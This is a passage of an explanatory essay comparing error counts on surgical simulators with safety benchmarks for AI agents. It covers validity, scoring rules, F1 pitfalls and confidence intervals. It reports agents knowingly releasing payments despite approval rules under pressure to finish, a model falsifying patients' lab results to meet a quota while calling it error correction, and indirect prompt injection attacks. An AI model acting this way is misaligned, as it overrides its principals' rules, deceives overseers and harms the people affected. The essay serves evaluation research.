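# Counting errors versus measuring competence in safety evaluations of autonomous agents

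## What an error count is supposed to show

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools (files, web pages, messages, code) over several steps to finish a task. In a safety evaluation, researchers give an agent practice tasks and record what it does wrong. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, and developers use it to compare how safely agents behave. The score is often an error count, which is the number of predefined mistakes or rule violations in the test, weighted or unweighted. An agent's violation rate is the share of tasks in which it broke a stated rule.

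Surgery has an older version of the same practice. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments while watching a screen. Trainees practise this on simulators that count their errors and score how long they take. For more than twenty years, surgical researchers have checked whether such scores predict performance in the operating room and patient outcomes.

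In both surgical training and agent evaluation, people infer from a low error count on a test that the surgeon or agent will be safe in practice. The FLS Program states this inference explicitly in its *FLS Information Bulletin*. It runs Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, an American course and exam, and expects surgeons who master it to operate with "greater safety, and with lower complication rates". Residents in obstetrics and gynaecology who graduate after May 2020 must pass the manual exam to become board certified, according to OBG Management's *Fundamentals of laparoscopic surgery (FLS) manual skills exam* (2021). With agents, people usually leave this inference unstated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who chooses a model for an agent by comparing the candidates on a single safety score.

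### Three tests

A box trainer is a box with openings for real surgical instruments and a camera that shows the inside on a monitor. In peg transfer, one of the five FLS tasks, the trainee lifts six plastic rings one by one off a pegboard, passes each in mid-air from one instrument to the other, sets it on a second pegboard, and then brings all six back (*The development of an eye movement-based deep learning system*). The *Technical Skills Proficiency-Based Training Curriculum* (2014), from the surgical society SAGES, sets the practice target at 48 seconds with no ring dropped outside the camera's view, twice in a row and then ten more times. SAGES took its targets from two experts who repeated each task five times. A ring that falls but stays in view does not count against the target, though picking it up uses up some of the time.

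A virtual reality simulator replaces the rings with a computer model of the body. On the LapSim, a widely studied simulator, trainees can remove a fallopian tube from a virtual patient with a pregnancy outside the womb. The machine combines 11 variables on time and quality into one total (*Instructor feedback versus no instructor feedback on performance*). For simpler LapSim exercises, Kengen, IJgosse and colleagues (2021), in *Speed versus damage*, measured the time in seconds, the number of times the trainee damaged tissue, and the depth of the worst wound in millimetres.

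*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 97 office scenarios across seven simulated organisations, with staff lists, internal documents and chat. In one scenario, company rules require two people to approve any payment, and the agent can see in the payment software that only one has. The user has handed over the work and left. The agent can do the permitted part and report back, or it can push the payment through to finish the job. A program then checks whether the protected item changed. Across 12 models, the violation rate for rules in documents averaged 32.2%, and it rose to 43.6% when the software running the agent repeatedly prompted it to continue until the task was done.

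### Competence, disposition and capability

Competence is the ability to do a task well and safely across the range of conditions met in practice. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Capability is what a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. An examiner at a box trainer mostly wants to measure competence and assumes the trainee is trying not to drop the rings. Lee and colleagues want to measure a disposition, namely whether agents that can usually release the payment will leave it alone.

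A damage count reflects partly what a person can do and partly what that person is trying to do. Kengen and colleagues had 83 medical students, nearly all complete beginners, do the same LapSim exercises twice in each session, once with feedback on their time and once with feedback on damage. Although their skill had not changed between one series and the next, the students were faster in every comparison when the feedback was about time, and they did less damage in all comparisons but one when it was about damage.

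Among agents, the confusion is reversed. A low violation rate can come from inability as well as restraint, because an agent that cannot do the work cannot easily break its rules. Lee and colleagues found that one small model, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tool at all, so some of its runs without violations were failures to carry out the task.

A broken rule can also have different causes. The psychologist James Reason sorted human errors by cause, and *OntoPret* (2025) summarises his categories as slips, where the execution goes wrong; lapses of memory; mistakes, where the plan or judgement was faulty; and intentional violations. Suppose an agent releases the payment with one signature. It may have meant to release a fully signed payment with a similar name, which is a slip. It may never have opened the finance procedure, and so not have known the rule. Or it may have read the procedure,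 noted that a signature was missing, and released the money anyway, which is a knowing violation. The error count is one in each case, although the remedies have little in common. Clearer file names might prevent the slip but would not stop an agent that overrides rules it has read.

Ignorance of the rules explains few of the violations in Unfinished-Bench. In 98.3% of 1,016 violations of document rules by agents under pressure to finish, the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's side before the agent used a work tool. Slips do not explain many of the violations either. Another AI model reviewed a sample of transcripts and found that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of 98 violations (89%), and that the most common reason for overriding a rule was the user's goal. In one run, the agent noted that an emergency option was meant for payments the bank had returned,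 then used it on a payment the bank had not returned. The sample came only from tasks in which the agent broke the rule under pressure and followed it otherwise, so the 89% may not hold for all violations. Saying that an agent "knew" a rule also means only that the rule appeared in the model's own text before it acted.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into its score. It grades each run from 0 to 5, with safe, self-corrected or negligent conduct at 2 and below and intentional violations at 3 and above. In one task, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite 50 in a day, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25, reasoning that they might be data entry errors, though nothing in the files supported this.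 Such a run is hard to grade because the model's text describes a knowing violation as the correction of a mistake, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. Li and colleagues left that decision to a panel of four AI judges. In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the judges agreed on whether a run scored 3 or higher.

### What validity means

Whether an error count is evidence of competence or disposition is a question of validity, and the terms for discussing it come from psychology. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes several kinds. One is predictive validity, the degree to which a score forecasts later performance or outcomes outside the test. In the paper's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something he does care about.

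Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is said to measure. It matters when no single outcome is good enough to define that quality. Cronbach and Meehl describe a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate, with the prediction that people who have it will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some stated probability. This is very close to the definition of a disposition. For example, "this agent respects approval rules" would mean that the agent nearly always leaves an unsigned payment alone when nobody is watching.

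Their worked example is a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating needs no further justification. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because there are rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. If high scorers also seem tense to their friends, that supports the anxiety explanation. If scores are unrelated to social class and career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. Scores on an agent benchmark also have rival explanations, and the helplessness of gpt-oss-20b is one of them.

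Cronbach and Meehl also warn that the outcome a test is compared with may be no better than the test. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. In surgery, the outcome is often a senior colleague's rating of an operation, made with a checklist or a global rating scale, and either can be a poor standard to judge a test against. A checklist marks specific actions as done, omitted or wrong, while a global rating scale grades overall qualities such as tissue handling or efficiency.

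Surgeons have long used "construct validity" in a narrower sense. Hughes, Fennelly and colleagues (2022), in *The Validation of Surgical Simulators*, report that in the surgical literature it usually means that a simulator can distinguish more skilled people from less skilled ones. A clearer name for this is a known-groups comparison, which checks that a test separates groups already believed to differ, such as experts and novices. Medical educators have stopped dividing validity into types. They treat it as a single concept and collect evidence for it from five sources, following *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME). Benchmarks for language models also have construct-validity problems, which Bean and colleagues reviewed across 445 benchmarks.

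| Source of evidence | What researchers look at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks represent the quality in question | Surgeons judge whether moving rings draws on the skills of a real operation |
| Response process | Whether test takers and raters arrive at the score in the intended way | An agent "keeps" the payment rule because it never opened the payment tool |
| Internal structure | Whether the parts of the test fit together and the score is reproducible | Four judges grade the same run |
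| Relations to other variables | Whether scores go together with the things they should, and only those | Researchers compare simulator errors with errors in the operating room |
| Consequences | What the test and the decisions based on it bring about | Residents spend hours on ring transfer because certification depends on it |

Predictive validity and known-groups comparisons both fall under relations to other variables. Hughes and colleagues warn that known-groups evidence can mislead on its own.

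Evidence from five sources can still be disorganized. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion and then to the decision, and looking for evidence where that reasoning is weakest. For peg transfer, the reasoning might be that a resident finished in 48 seconds without a drop, that she would do so again next week, that she has the hand skills laparoscopy requires, that her patients will have fewer complications, and that the board should certify her. Each step needs its own support, because evidence for an early step does not establish a later one. For example, SAGES states that all trainees who completed its practice curriculum later passed the skills exam. This supports using the curriculum to prepare for the exam, but it is not evidence that the trainees' patients will have fewer complications.

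Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, holds that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of scores, not the test itself, and that more ambitious claims need more support. Calling a test "valid" is therefore imprecise. Li and colleagues follow this advice by offering their own benchmark for specific uses: comparing models on the same scenarios, checking new versions of a model against old ones, and studying how the wording of a task changes behaviour. They say it should not be used to estimate how often incidents will happen in deployment or as a general safety certificate.

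In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that support for what a score means and support for what people do with it are incompatible concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back. This disagreement matters less here because Kane also accepts that validating an interpretation does not validate a use built on it. For example, a benchmark could measure very well whether an agent follows rules and still be a poor basis for deciding where to deploy it.

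### Correlations and confidence intervals

Most of the evidence on these questions consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and +1 that shows how closely two measurements are related across a group. At +1 they always rise together, at −1 one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 there is no steady trend. The common version, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's version, ρ, uses only rank order.

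Suppose five trainees rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a simulator, from fewest errors to most, and a senior surgeon ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 from best to worst in the operating room. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a trainee's two ranks and n is the number of trainees. Here Σd² = 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which is strong agreement. The sign depends on the direction of the scales, so a useful simulator should give a negative correlation when a researcher compares raw error counts with a rating on which higher is better.

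Correlations from small samples are unreliable. Wang and colleagues compared two safety benchmarks on seven models and found a correlation of −0.64, which suggests that models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A correlation also weakens when the people or models tested differ little from one another, a problem called range restriction. If all five trainees make one or two errors, their order is mostly luck, and even a good simulator will seem to predict nothing.

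A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. In Unfinished-Bench, pressure to finish raised one model's violation rate by 24.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17.5 to 32.0. The whole interval is well above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

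Intervals are most instructive when the count is zero. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 through 40 scenarios in two wordings each, for 80 runs, and saw no intentional violation. The upper end of the 95% interval is 8.81%. They calculated the interval from 40 scenarios rather than 80 runs because two runs of nearly the same task are not independent evidence. If the true failure rate per scenario is p, the chance of 40 clean scenarios is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, when p reaches 0.0881. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of roughly one scenario in eleven. The interval accounts only for chance in which scenarios of this kind were sampled, not for whether they resemble real work.

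### The kinds of study

Researchers have tested in several ways whether a score is evidence of safety, and the designs differ in what they can establish. A known-groups comparison can discredit a test more easily than it can validate one. If experts score no better than novices, something is badly wrong, but if they do score better, the reason may not be skill, because experts also differ from novices in many other ways. Studies that follow trainees from the simulator into the operating room test prediction directly, as far as the ratings made there can be trusted. Other researchers count errors in real operations and look at what happened to the patients, which shows whether such errors matter. Close study of what precedes and follows an error also captures recovery, which a bare count omits. Recovery means that someone notices the error and limits or undoes its effects. For agents, comparing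 benchmarks with one another shows whether one score can replace another, though two benchmarks may agree and both fail to predict behaviour in deployment. Comparing test scores with behaviour outside the test is the closest equivalent to following a trainee into the operating room.

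## How the scores are calculated and what they leave out

A safety score depends on the scoring rule as well as on the person or agent tested. The rule sets which events count as errors, how much weight each one gets, and whether the total is divided by all tasks or only some. These choices can change who scores higher, and most are simple enough to check by hand.

### The FLS formula

The hands-on part of FLS began as MISTELS, a set of box trainer tasks that surgeons at McGill University in Montreal developed in the 1990s. Derossis, Antoniuk and Fried (1999), in *Evaluation of Laparoscopic Skills*, tested ten residents on three of the tasks and set out the scoring rule in full:

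score = (cutoff time − completion time) − penalty

The cutoff is 300 seconds each for moving pegs and cutting a circle out of gauze, and 600 seconds for placing a stitch and tying it inside the box. A trainee who exceeds the cutoff gets no points for time, however good the work is.

Each task has its own penalty. In the peg task, it is the percentage of pegs the trainee drops out of view, so losing one of six adds about 17 points. In the circle task, it is the percentage by which the cut area deviates from a perfect circle. In the stitching task, the trainee closes a slit in a soft rubber drain. The penalty is the distance in millimetres between the stitch and its marks, plus any gap left in the slit, plus 10 points if the knot slips or 20 if it comes apart.

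Because one point of penalty cancels one second of speed, very different performances can earn the same score. Here are two invented trainees on the stitching task:

| | Fast, careless trainee | Slow, careful trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 200 seconds | 228 seconds |
| Distance of stitch from marks | 4 mm | 0 mm |
| Gap left in the slit | 4 mm | 0 mm |
| Knot | Comes apart (20 points) | Secure (0 points) |
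| Score | 600 − 200 − 28 = 372 | 600 − 228 − 0 = 372 |

Only one of them has closed the slit. A failed knot can matter far more than 20 seconds in a patient. Fried, Feldman and colleagues (2004) explain in *Proving the Value of Simulation in Laparoscopic Surgery* that a surgeon has to tighten a loop around a vessel or duct firmly enough that the vessel or duct doesn't leak and the loop doesn't slip off.

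Time also has the largest effect on the total in practice. The residents Derossis and colleagues followed averaged 252 points on the stitching task at first and 379 two years later. The worst possible knot loses 20 points, so better knots can explain at most 20 of the 127 points they gained, and speed probably explains most of the rest. *Early-phase laparoscopic skill acquisition in veterinary students* likewise finds that completion time disproportionately influences simulator assessments in general.

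The formula can still be a good test of skill. If the trainees who tie poor knots are mostly also the slow ones, time is a good sign of skill, and the total will rank people well even though the penalty for a failed knot is far too low to reflect the harm it could do. In that case the formula measures skill, even though it counts errors, and is a poor estimate of danger. The penalty may also affect how people practise. Kengen and colleagues' students worked faster or more gently depending on which kind of feedback they got, and a trainee who knows that a failed knot adds only 20 seconds has some reason to hurry.

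The later version of MISTELS has five tasks, which Fried and colleagues scored by the same rule. They then divided each task's score by a target based on the results of excellent senior trainees, so that 100 means excellent. This puts the tasks on a common scale, but it does not change how many seconds an error counts for within a task, because the division scales both equally. Other simulators also combine time and errors in one score. *Laparoscopic skills simulator*, a study of gynaecologists and novices, adds penalty points to the completion time, so lower scores are better. *Training programme in gasless laparoscopy for rural surgeons of India (TARGET study)* subtracts the time from a cutoff, as at McGill, and gives zero to anyone who reaches the cutoff.

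### What virtual reality simulators record

The LapSim keeps errors and time apart in its basic exercises. In every exercise it records the time, the distance the instruments travel and how much they turn. Depending on the exercise, it also records these errors:

- tissue damage, both as the number of touches and as millimetres of deformation
- badly placed or dropped clips
- blood loss
- ripped vessels
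- misses with an instrument
- damage from overstretching

In the clipping exercise, for example, the trainee has to cut a vessel between two clips. If the trainee stretches the vessel too far, it bleeds, and the trainee has to suck away the blood and place a new clip.

Separate measures avoid a fixed penalty for each error, but someone still has to choose which ones to use. Steigerwald, Park and colleagues (2015) had to do this in *The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery and LapVR evaluation metrics may not correlate* because the LapVR, another virtual reality simulator, has no validated overall score. They hand-picked the measures that earlier research supported. Of the 15 they kept across five exercises, only one, the number of unsuccessful cuts, is plainly an error count. Most of the others are times and path lengths. A study can therefore report that "simulator scores" predict something,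 or fail to, even though errors hardly contribute to those scores.

### How agent benchmarks keep score

Agent benchmarks differ from one another at least as much as surgical simulators do. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a model judges records of what agents have done, and the model takes no actions itself. Each of the 569 records contains the user's request, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the software's responses. In one record, a user who is leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too. The model reads each record, writes an analysis and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Human annotators had already labelled every record. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" answers that were correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that it identified).

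InjecAgent tests agents against indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read during a task. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a note containing an instruction to grant an outsider permanent access to the user's smart lock. The score is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the hidden instruction. *InjecAgent* (2024) reports this rate both for all cases and for only those in which the agent gave a valid output.

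AgentHarm measures how far an agent goes with a harmful multi-step request. Each task has a list of criteria, and the harm score is the average share that the agent meets. Another AI model helps grade the results. Wang and colleagues subtract the harm score from 1 to get a safety score, so an agent that meets three of five criteria gets 0.4 for that task. The grader also records whether the agent refused, but this does not affect the score, and an agent that attempts the task but meets none of the criteria counts as safe.

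AgentDojo also tests resistance to injected instructions, but it has separate scores for security and utility. The agent works in a simulated environment, and a program checks the final state to see whether the attack succeeded (security) and whether the agent finished the user's task (utility). An agent that resists every attack by doing nothing gets a good security score and a poor utility score.

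ST-WebAgentBench, Levy and colleagues' benchmark for agents that use websites, combines task completion and policy violations in one score. An agent gets credit for a task only if it completes the task without breaking any applicable policy, so an agent that does nothing scores zero. If one agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a policy in 20 of those, and another completes 40 and breaks none, both score 40%. The first agent may be more useful or more dangerous than the second, depending on what the violations were, but the difference between them is visible only if violations are also counted separately.

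### An audit of four benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues audited R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo to see whether a developer choosing a model could use one score in place of another. They ran each benchmark with its official code and scorer on up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent gave usable scores for all 22, R-Judge for 21, AgentHarm for 19 and AgentDojo for only five. To check how far safety scores follow general knowledge, they also tested the models on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which consists of hard science questions.

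Each model took each test once, and the team planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all their analyses exploratory. The same models ranked differently on different benchmarks. The audit's firmest result, however, does not depend on a sample of models, because it follows from the definition of F1.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

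Now take a "model" that answers "unsafe" every time without reading the record. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its alarms are right exactly as often as records are unsafe, so its precision equals the share of unsafe records, π. Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

The released version of R-Judge has 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe, so the unsafe share is π = 0.527 and labelling every record unsafe gives F1 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. They scored badly because they missed many unsafe records, and F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe one. The score for labelling everything unsafe rises with the share of unsafe records and would reach 0.947 if 90% were unsafe.

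Yuan and colleagues compared the 11 models they tested with random guessing, which scored 0.513. Only GPT-4o, at 0.745, scored higher than labelling every record unsafe would, and the next best model reached 0.610. Their results also show that a model can rank highly while flagging almost everything. On the records that involved attacks, Llama-2-7b flagged 91.5% of the unsafe ones but recognised only 7.5% of the safe ones as safe, and it still came third of the 11.

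F1 can also give nearly equal scores to models with opposite faults, much as the FLS formula does with trainees. In the audit, o3-mini recognised 97% of safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of them, yet its F1, calculated from other figures that Wang and colleagues report, is about 0.70. Used as a monitor, o3-mini would miss nearly half of the unsafe actions, while Llama-3.1-8B would raise an alarm for almost everything.

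Balanced accuracy is a simple remedy for this particular fault. It averages the share of unsafe records and the share of safe records that a model identifies correctly, so giving the same answer for every record scores only 0.5. On this measure, o3-mini scores 0.76 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.52. The constant answer's score of 0.690 on the original measure depends only on the mix of records, but the number of models below it depends on which were tested, and newer models may all score above it.

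### Severity

Other omissions are harder to repair because the missing information never enters the count. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks, most of them for chatbots rather than agents. It finds that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on binary rates, which count each case as a pass or a failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those base the levels on earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. One author coded the benchmarks and another checked the coding, and the team advises readers to treat the counts as trends rather than exact figures.

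Grading severity creates its own problem, because the result depends on the weights. Yu and colleagues used a four-level scale for a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, and drew on experts to weight the levels 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose agent A commits five violations at the lowest harmful level and agent B commits one at the highest. The table compares them under three scoring rules, where a lower total is better.

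| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare count | 5 | 1 | B |
| Level numbers as weights (1, 2, 3) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 3 = 3 | B |
| Expert weights (0.1, 0.4, 1) | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | A |

The expert weights reverse the ranking of the same agents, but they come from a different field and may not suit office agents at all. A bare count also uses weights, because it gives every violation a weight of 1. That is reasonable when all violations in a test are about equally bad, but much less so when the same total includes an email sent without approval and a deleted database.

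### Opportunities

A count also means little without the number of chances an agent had to go wrong. Suppose a busy agent opens the payment software in all 100 tasks and breaks the approval rule in 20, while an idle agent opens it in only 20 tasks and breaks the rule in 10. The idle agent looks safer across all 100 tasks, with a violation rate of 10% against 20%, but it broke the rule in 50% of the tasks in which it opened the software, compared with 20% for the busy agent.

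InjecAgent shows how much the treatment of invalid outputs can affect real models' scores. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same 300 cases, but the share with valid output ranged from 38.7% to 100%. They calculated resistance to attack in three ways: excluding invalid outputs, counting them all as successful attacks, and counting them all as safe.

| Model | Valid outputs | Valid outputs only | Invalid counted as attack success | Invalid counted as safe |
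|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 297 of 300 | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B resisted 37 attacks and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted more than 200, but Llama ranks higher if every invalid output counts as safe. If invalid outputs are excluded, the models are no longer compared on the same cases, and a model whose invalid outputs come mainly from difficult cases may benefit. Failed attacks also count equally whatever their cause. *InjecAgent* graded the replies that followed failed attacks and found that weaker models were more likely to write something irrelevant, while Claude-2 often warned the user about the suspicious content.

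Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to break a rule. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p at each of k independent decision points, the chance of at least one violation in the task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, this chance is 4.9% with five decision points and 39.5% with fifty. An agent with the same tendency to break rules can therefore have very different violation rates on two benchmarks whose tasks differ in length.

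Opportunities in use may differ even more than opportunities in a test. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a chatbot's failure rate on each kind of request by how common that kind is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of requests in the category of hate and toxicity and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, about a threefold difference. But hateful requests made up 0.14% of real conversations in their data and sexual ones 5.93%. The products are about 7 in 100,000 and 9 in 1,000, a difference of roughly 130 times. (The figure that Yu and colleagues print for sexual content is lower and does not follow from their own formula.)

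The same approach can include severity. In another example, Yu and colleagues start from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests in the HarmBench benchmark. They multiply it by the share of queries that use such attacks (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (about 0.2%), the yearly queries on a medium-sized platform (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591). The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. They rightly call this an illustration, because a tenfold error in any factor changes the result tenfold. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, and the other factors needed to estimate the risk have to come from other sources.

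### Rare events

Some violations are so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably miss them. Li and colleagues' 40 clean scenarios left room for a failure rate of nearly 9%, and the same calculation applies to longer tests. For 300 independent tasks, the highest violation rate p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which (1 − p)³⁰⁰ falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

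An agent with a perfect score on 300 tasks could therefore still have a violation rate of up to about 1%, or about 10,000 violations in a million tasks. This is a one-sided upper bound with a 5% cut-off. The 2.5% cut-off that Li and colleagues used would give 1.2%. The one-sided bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tasks, so a tester would need about 300,000 tasks without a violation to show with the same confidence that an agent breaks a rule less than once in 100,000 tasks.

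The bound is an upper limit. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show whether it is. An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of completing 300 tasks without a violation, and one that breaks a rule once in a million tasks has a more than 99.9% chance. Both will usually appear at the top of the table with zero violations, although the first breaks rules a thousand times as often.

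The calculation also assumes that the 300 tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do. The true error rate can exceed the bound if the tasks are easier than real work, and may be much lower if they are designed to provoke errors, as attacks are.

Yu and colleagues found that 198 of the 210 benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty in their results, but typically through disclaimers. Most report a single figure without a confidence interval, and efforts to reduce uncertainty focus mainly on agreement among graders. Such agreement is useful, but it does not show how many violations a larger test would have found.

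### The case for counting

Counting has advantages over asking an expert for an opinion. When Derossis and colleagues wrote, most teaching hospitals assessed a resident's technical skill with a few items on a checklist form. A formula with fixed penalties gives the same result whoever applies it, as long as the measurements agree. Fried and colleagues trained assessors at five other sites and compared 80 surgeons tested there with 135 from McGill. After they adjusted for level of training, the site made no detectable difference to the score (P = 0.87). Earlier studies of MISTELS had found that scores were similar between assessors and when people retook the test. Expert ratings can also be consistent. Agreement between the two trained observers who rated residents in the operating room exceeded 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But observers need training and must spend time on every operation,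 while a program can score thousands of agent runs overnight.

The agent benchmarks score models consistently across different samples of their items. Wang and colleagues split the test items at random into two halves, scored every model on each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. After a standard correction for each half being shorter than the full test, the correlations for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm were 0.96 or higher. Chance in which items a benchmark contains therefore explains little of the difference between models. This consistency doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing, since a model that always answered "unsafe" would also get much the same score on either half.

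Explicit rules also let outsiders find mistakes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a benchmark whose program added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection whether or not the agent had chosen it. The attack counted as a success even if the agent would have ignored the tool. When the agent could choose freely, the attack success rate fell. Wang and colleagues could calculate the score for giving the same answer every time because R-Judge's records, labels and formula are public. Nobody can recalculate a senior surgeon's rating of three out of five for a resident's tissue handling in this way, although the rating may well be right.

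Reworking a score requires its components, not only the total. If the times and penalties are recorded separately, a surgeon who thinks 20 points is too little for a failed knot can raise the penalty to 200, which drops the fast trainee in the example from 372 points to 192. For benchmarks like R-Judge, Wang and colleagues ask for the equivalent, a table of how many unsafe records the model caught and missed, and how many safe ones it cleared and flagged.

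## Tests that separate experts from novices, or strong models from weak ones

A sensible scoring rule can still produce a score that measures the wrong quality. In surgery, the most common check is a known-groups comparison, in which researchers call a simulator valid if experienced surgeons score better than beginners. *Evaluation of a Virtual Reality Percutaneous Nephrolithotomy (PCNL) Surgical Simulator*, which covers a simulator for removing kidney stones through a puncture in the skin, states that the simulator must distinguish novices from experts to establish construct validity.

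### Experienced surgeons on simulators

In a typical study of this kind, *Virtual reality as a metric for the assessment of laparoscopic psychomotor skills* (Gallagher and Satava, 2002) compared 12 surgeons who had done more than 50 keyhole procedures, 12 who had done fewer than 10, and 12 novices. Everyone completed ten trials on the MIST VR, an early virtual reality trainer. The experienced surgeons were faster, made fewer errors, performed more consistently, and were more economical with their movements and with diathermy, the electric current surgeons use to cut and seal tissue. Chance would rarely produce differences this large (P < 0.01), so the error count on this machine reflects more than noise.

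These are differences between group averages, and individual surgeons vary widely. *Psychomotor skills assessment in practicing surgeons experienced in performing advanced laparoscopic procedures* (2003) covers 210 surgeons at a meeting of the American College of Surgeons. All reported more than 50 laparoscopic procedures, enough to qualify for Gallagher and Satava's experienced group. They did a cutting task in a box trainer and a similar one in virtual reality, twice each. Among the 195 with complete data, between 2% and 12% scored more than two standard deviations from the mean, and some scored 20 standard deviations away.

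A standard deviation is a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 5% of people lie more than two standard deviations away and almost nobody lies more than five away. The lower percentages are therefore unremarkable, but 20 standard deviations is extraordinary. (No score in a group of 195 can lie more than about 14 standard deviations from that group's own mean, so the most extreme figures must have a different baseline, such as several attempts pooled together.)

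Some experienced surgeons may have poor hand skills, which would make experience a poor proxy for skill when researchers form their groups. Or the tasks may not have measured what makes these surgeons competent. The study does not show which explanation is right, because it did not compare the scores with the surgeons' performance in operations. Bad luck on one attempt is less likely, since scores on the two attempts correlated at 0.47 to 0.64.

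Few researchers went on to test whether scores predicted later performance. *Methodologies for establishing validity in surgical simulation studies* (Van Nortwick, Lendvay and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 83 validation studies. Of these, 60% looked at construct validity, usually in the known-groups sense. Another 24% looked at concurrent validity, meaning agreement with another measure taken at about the same time. Only 5%, about four studies, looked at predictive validity. The average study had 37 participants, and 82% were single-institution studies. In about a third of the studies that used human raters, the raters knew whom they were rating, which can favour the experts.

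In the same review, task time was an outcome in 86% of the studies and technical errors in only 48%. A simulator's reputation for validity may therefore come mostly from evidence that experts are faster than novices.

### Why a difference between groups proves little

Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the problem with relying on comparisons between experts and novices. In their example, a test meant to measure suturing measures only sterile technique. A researcher gives it to medical students and senior physicians, finds that the physicians score higher, and concludes that the test measures suturing. The conclusion is false, but a good suturing test would have produced the same result, because senior physicians are better at both skills.

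In a real study, the researcher has only the scores. Confidence, familiarity with the instruments or knowledge of anatomy could explain the difference as well as suturing skill could. This problem is called confounding. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, itself an expert–novice study, mentions the nickname "grey hair index" for it, since experts are also more likely to have grey hair.

Cook concludes, in a passage that Cook and Hatala quote, that confirming an expected difference "adds little to the validity argument". A missing difference counts heavily against a test, but only if the groups really do differ in the skill and the study is large enough to detect it. With 37 participants and some very poor performers among the experts, a useful test could fail by chance.

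Cook and Hatala also report that, of 417 studies of simulation-based assessments in the health professions, 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those offered no other evidence. Only 128 of the 417 compared the scores with a separate measure. Cook and Hatala suspect that researchers compare experts with novices partly because it is convenient, since a hospital has students and senior staff at hand.

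### An invented score that tracks age

Suppose a company sells a simulator whose score is the user's age in years. A hospital tests it on five first-year residents and five senior surgeons, and also knows how many of each person's patients have complications.

| Resident's score (age) | Complications | Surgeon's score (age) | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9% | 42 | 3% |
| 25 | 12% | 46 | 6% |
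| 26 | 10% | 50 | 4% |
| 27 | 8% | 54 | 2% |
| 28 | 11% | 58 | 5% |

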